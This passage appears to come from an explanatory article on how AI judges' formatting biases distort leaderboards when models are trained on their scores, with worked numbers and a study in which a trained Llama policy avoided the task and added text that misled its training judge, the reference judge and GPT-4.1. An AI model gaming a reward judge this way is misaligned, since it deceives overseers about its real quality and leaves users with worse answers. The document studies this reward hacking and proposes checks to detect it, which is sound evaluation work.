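To find out how much to subtract, people have to compare the same paired versions that the judge compared. Soumik's human figure, 57% for markdown, comes from 30 pairs and has a standard error of 6 to 9 points, so people may be indifferent to markdown or may clearly prefer it. About 400 pairs would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, enough to distinguish a 57% preference from no preference.

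## Re-checking the ranking after a model has been trained on the judge

Whether a bias is shared depends on the models being compared, and training changes a model. A judge that ranked three models correctly last month may therefore rank them wrongly today, even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

In the running example, A, B and C each start with headed sections in about 30% of their answers, and the judge ranks them correctly. Suppose A's developer trains A on the judge's scores, with no KL penalty, until every answer has headings and nothing else has changed. The new headings lower true quality by 0.2 points on the 70% of answers that used to be plain, so A's average true quality falls from 6.0 to 5.86. The judge now adds its 1.2 points for headings to all of A's answers, so A's judged average rises from 6.36 to 7.06. The judge therefore ranks A above B, whose judged average is still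 6.884, although B's true quality is 0.64 points higher.

The judge's slope is unchanged, but A's average bias has risen from 0.36 to 1.2 while B's is still 0.384. A now has an undeserved advantage of 0.816 points over B, which is more than B's true lead, so the pair no longer meets the condition for a correct order.

A passes B once its feature share exceeds 82%. If only the headings changed, a KL penalty with λ = 0.5 would stop the share at 76% and leave A at 6.82, just behind B. But in the earlier calculation, the same training also improved the content by 0.18 points, which takes A to 7.00 and puts it ahead of B. A really has improved, from 6.0 to 6.09, but not enough to deserve a rank above B.

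### When the other developers do the same

B's developer, and then C's, may respond by training on the same judge. The table shows the judged averages if each model goes to 100% in turn.

| Models trained on the judge | A | B | C | Judged order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.360 | 6.884 | 7.536 | C, B, A (right) |
| A | 7.060 | 6.884 | 7.536 | C, A, B (wrong) |
| A and B | 7.060 | 7.564 | 7.536 | B, C, A (wrong) |
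| A, B and C | 7.060 | 7.564 | 8.256 | C, B, A (right) |

In the third row, B takes first place from C, although C is better by more than 0.8 points. C's developer can regain first place by training C on the judge too, but this makes C slightly worse.

In the last row, the bias is 1.2 for every model, so it is entirely shared again. The judged gaps now equal the true gaps, which they didn't quite do before any model was trained. But each model has lost about 0.14 points of true quality, while its judged average has risen by about 0.7. A leaderboard of average scores would show this as progress, while a Bradley–Terry leaderboard would show no rise because its overall level is arbitrary.

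Keeping the old version of A on the leaderboard doesn't reveal the decline if the same judge scores both versions, because the old version gets 6.36 and the new one 7.06.

An unchanged model does help with a different problem, a judge whose standard shifts over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million human votes on Chatbot Arena comparing models whose versions stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17%. The rise continued in 2024, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so the ranking did not show that voters had become harder to satisfy. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other fixed models and subtracted it, the average trend fell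 from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This correction works only because the drift, unlike the heading bonus, affected nearly all the fixed models in the same direction.

### Whether style has risen on real leaderboards

Answers on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, have become longer and more heavily formatted. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared answers from two periods about a year apart.

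| Average answer | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Headings | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Passages in bold | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Bullet points | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Share with a table | 2% | 10% |
| Share with emoji | 2% | 15% |

Some of this may come from a change in what people asked. Requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19% of the English conversations, and maths fell from 11% to 4%. But newer models still tended to write longer answers when Caoui controlled for topic. The differences between developers were large. Models from xAI and Google wrote the most, and Anthropic's consistently wrote less. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in about 30% to 40% of their answers, while Anthropic's models rarely used them.

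Less direct evidence points the same way. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. These rates may not hold on a leaderboard like LMArena, where people ask different questions. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models about 300 prompts that need only a very short answer. The typical excess length differed by a factor of about ten between models, so length is far from equal across models.

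These differences can affect rankings. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting the ranking for formatting alone moved one version of Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th out of 116. Adjusting for length and vocabulary as well moved 36 models by ten places or more. If all 116 models wrote in the same style, the adjustment would have changed almost nothing. These leaderboards therefore look more like the middle rows of the running example than the last one.

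None of this shows that training on judges caused the rise. The voters on both sites are people, and they may simply like formatted answers. But some evidence suggests that developers optimize for such votes. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the version of a model Meta released was not tuned for Chatbot Arena and so ranked "further down". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some developers get much more of the Arena's data than others, which lets them overfit to it.

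### A policy that fooled the reference judge too

Headings are easy to count, but a policy can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge that nobody has thought to measure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues compared several judges on how closely they agreed with a stronger judge and on what happened when policies were trained on their judgments.

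The stronger judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these fine-tuned judges gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first, which most had learned to do by imitating the reference judge. The researchers measured the fine-tuned judges' agreement with the reference judge on 738 other answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

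Three small models were then trained with GRPO on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. The training judge and the reference judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation of the reference judge | 86.0 | Low |
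| 4B, reasoning, imitating the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

Most policies trained on judges that didn't reason eventually got the top score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak before it, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. A judge's agreement with the reference didn't predict the outcome. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained on it failed. The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement, but the policies trained on them had opposite results.

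Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found that it used the same strategy throughout. It avoided the task and added text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. The reference judge gave these answers high scores, which made it look as if the reasoning judges had solved the problem. It still gave such answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target this behaviour.

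The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. On hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, but this was still slightly ahead of Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. Another Llama policy, trained on a judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close behind o3 on both. Those scores already include Arena-Hard's style correction, so adjusting for length and formatting did not expose the policy.

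The agreement figures come from scores for fixed answers. Nobody used the Qwen3 judges to rank models, so the experiment can't show that a judge with a good ranking record failed as a reward. The Arena-Hard result is closer to the running example because the familiar models are in a plausible order, but one policy with an unusual way of answering ranked undeservedly near the top.

The misleading answers also fooled GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that judged with different prompts and a different verdict format from the judge used in training, a Qwen model from Alibaba. The two judges are not fully independent, because the Qwen judge had learned its scoring from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so this kind of transfer may depend on the starting model.

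### Four checks after training

The first check needs only a script that counts how often each feature appears in the starting model's and the trained model's answers to the same new prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes a comparison of this kind for Llama-3.3-70B. After training with one reward model, its answers were much longer and had more headings, bold type and list items. Training with another reward model made them slightly shorter.

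The counts also give a rough estimate of how much of an improvement is real. The share of Model A's answers with headings rose by 70 percentage points, which at a slope of 1.2 adds 0.84 points of bias. The model's judged average rose by only 0.70 points, so its true quality fell by an estimated 0.14 points. This assumes that headings are the judge's only bias and that the slope is the same for the trained model's answers.

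The second check is to repeat the paired-version test on the trained model. Training favours whichever kinds of headings the judge overrates most, so the old slope may no longer apply. Model A's answers all have headings already, so the test can now measure the bonus only by removing them. Adding headings changes nothing, but that doesn't mean the judge has lost its bias. The same caution applies to the exploiting model in *When the Judge Gets Played*, which mostly stopped gaining from reformatting.

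Removing all headings lowers A's average by 1.0 point, B's by 0.32 and C's by 0.28. The three models then score 6.06, 6.564 and 7.256, which is the right order. But we can't tell from these scores that A has become worse, because removing the headings removes the harm they do along with the bonus. A's plain answers would also have scored 6.06 before training.

Scoring the old and new versions with a measure that doesn't have the bias can reveal such a decline. The measure can be an answer key for factual questions or a set of hidden tests for programs. Open-ended answers usually need human graders. If the difference between experts' scores for the two versions has a standard deviation of 1 point across prompts, about 400 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.14 points. The experts should grade both versions in the same period without knowing which is which. Otherwise a change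 in their standard, like the one on Chatbot Arena, could look like a change in the model.

A cheaper substitute is to adjust for style in the Bradley–Terry fit, as Arena does in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, but this corrects only for the features included in the fit. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that it measured capability better than the raw one. They recommend publishing both. A second AI judge is also a weak substitute, even one as large as gpt-oss-120b.

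Finally, someone should read a sample of the trained model's answers. If a model uses a trick in 5% of its answers, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Adding some of the highest-scoring answers, and some whose scores rose most compared with the starting model, also helps, because a trick that raises scores is more common among them. Reading the Llama policy's answers would have revealed its trick almost immediately, since every answer the researchers inspected used the same strategy.
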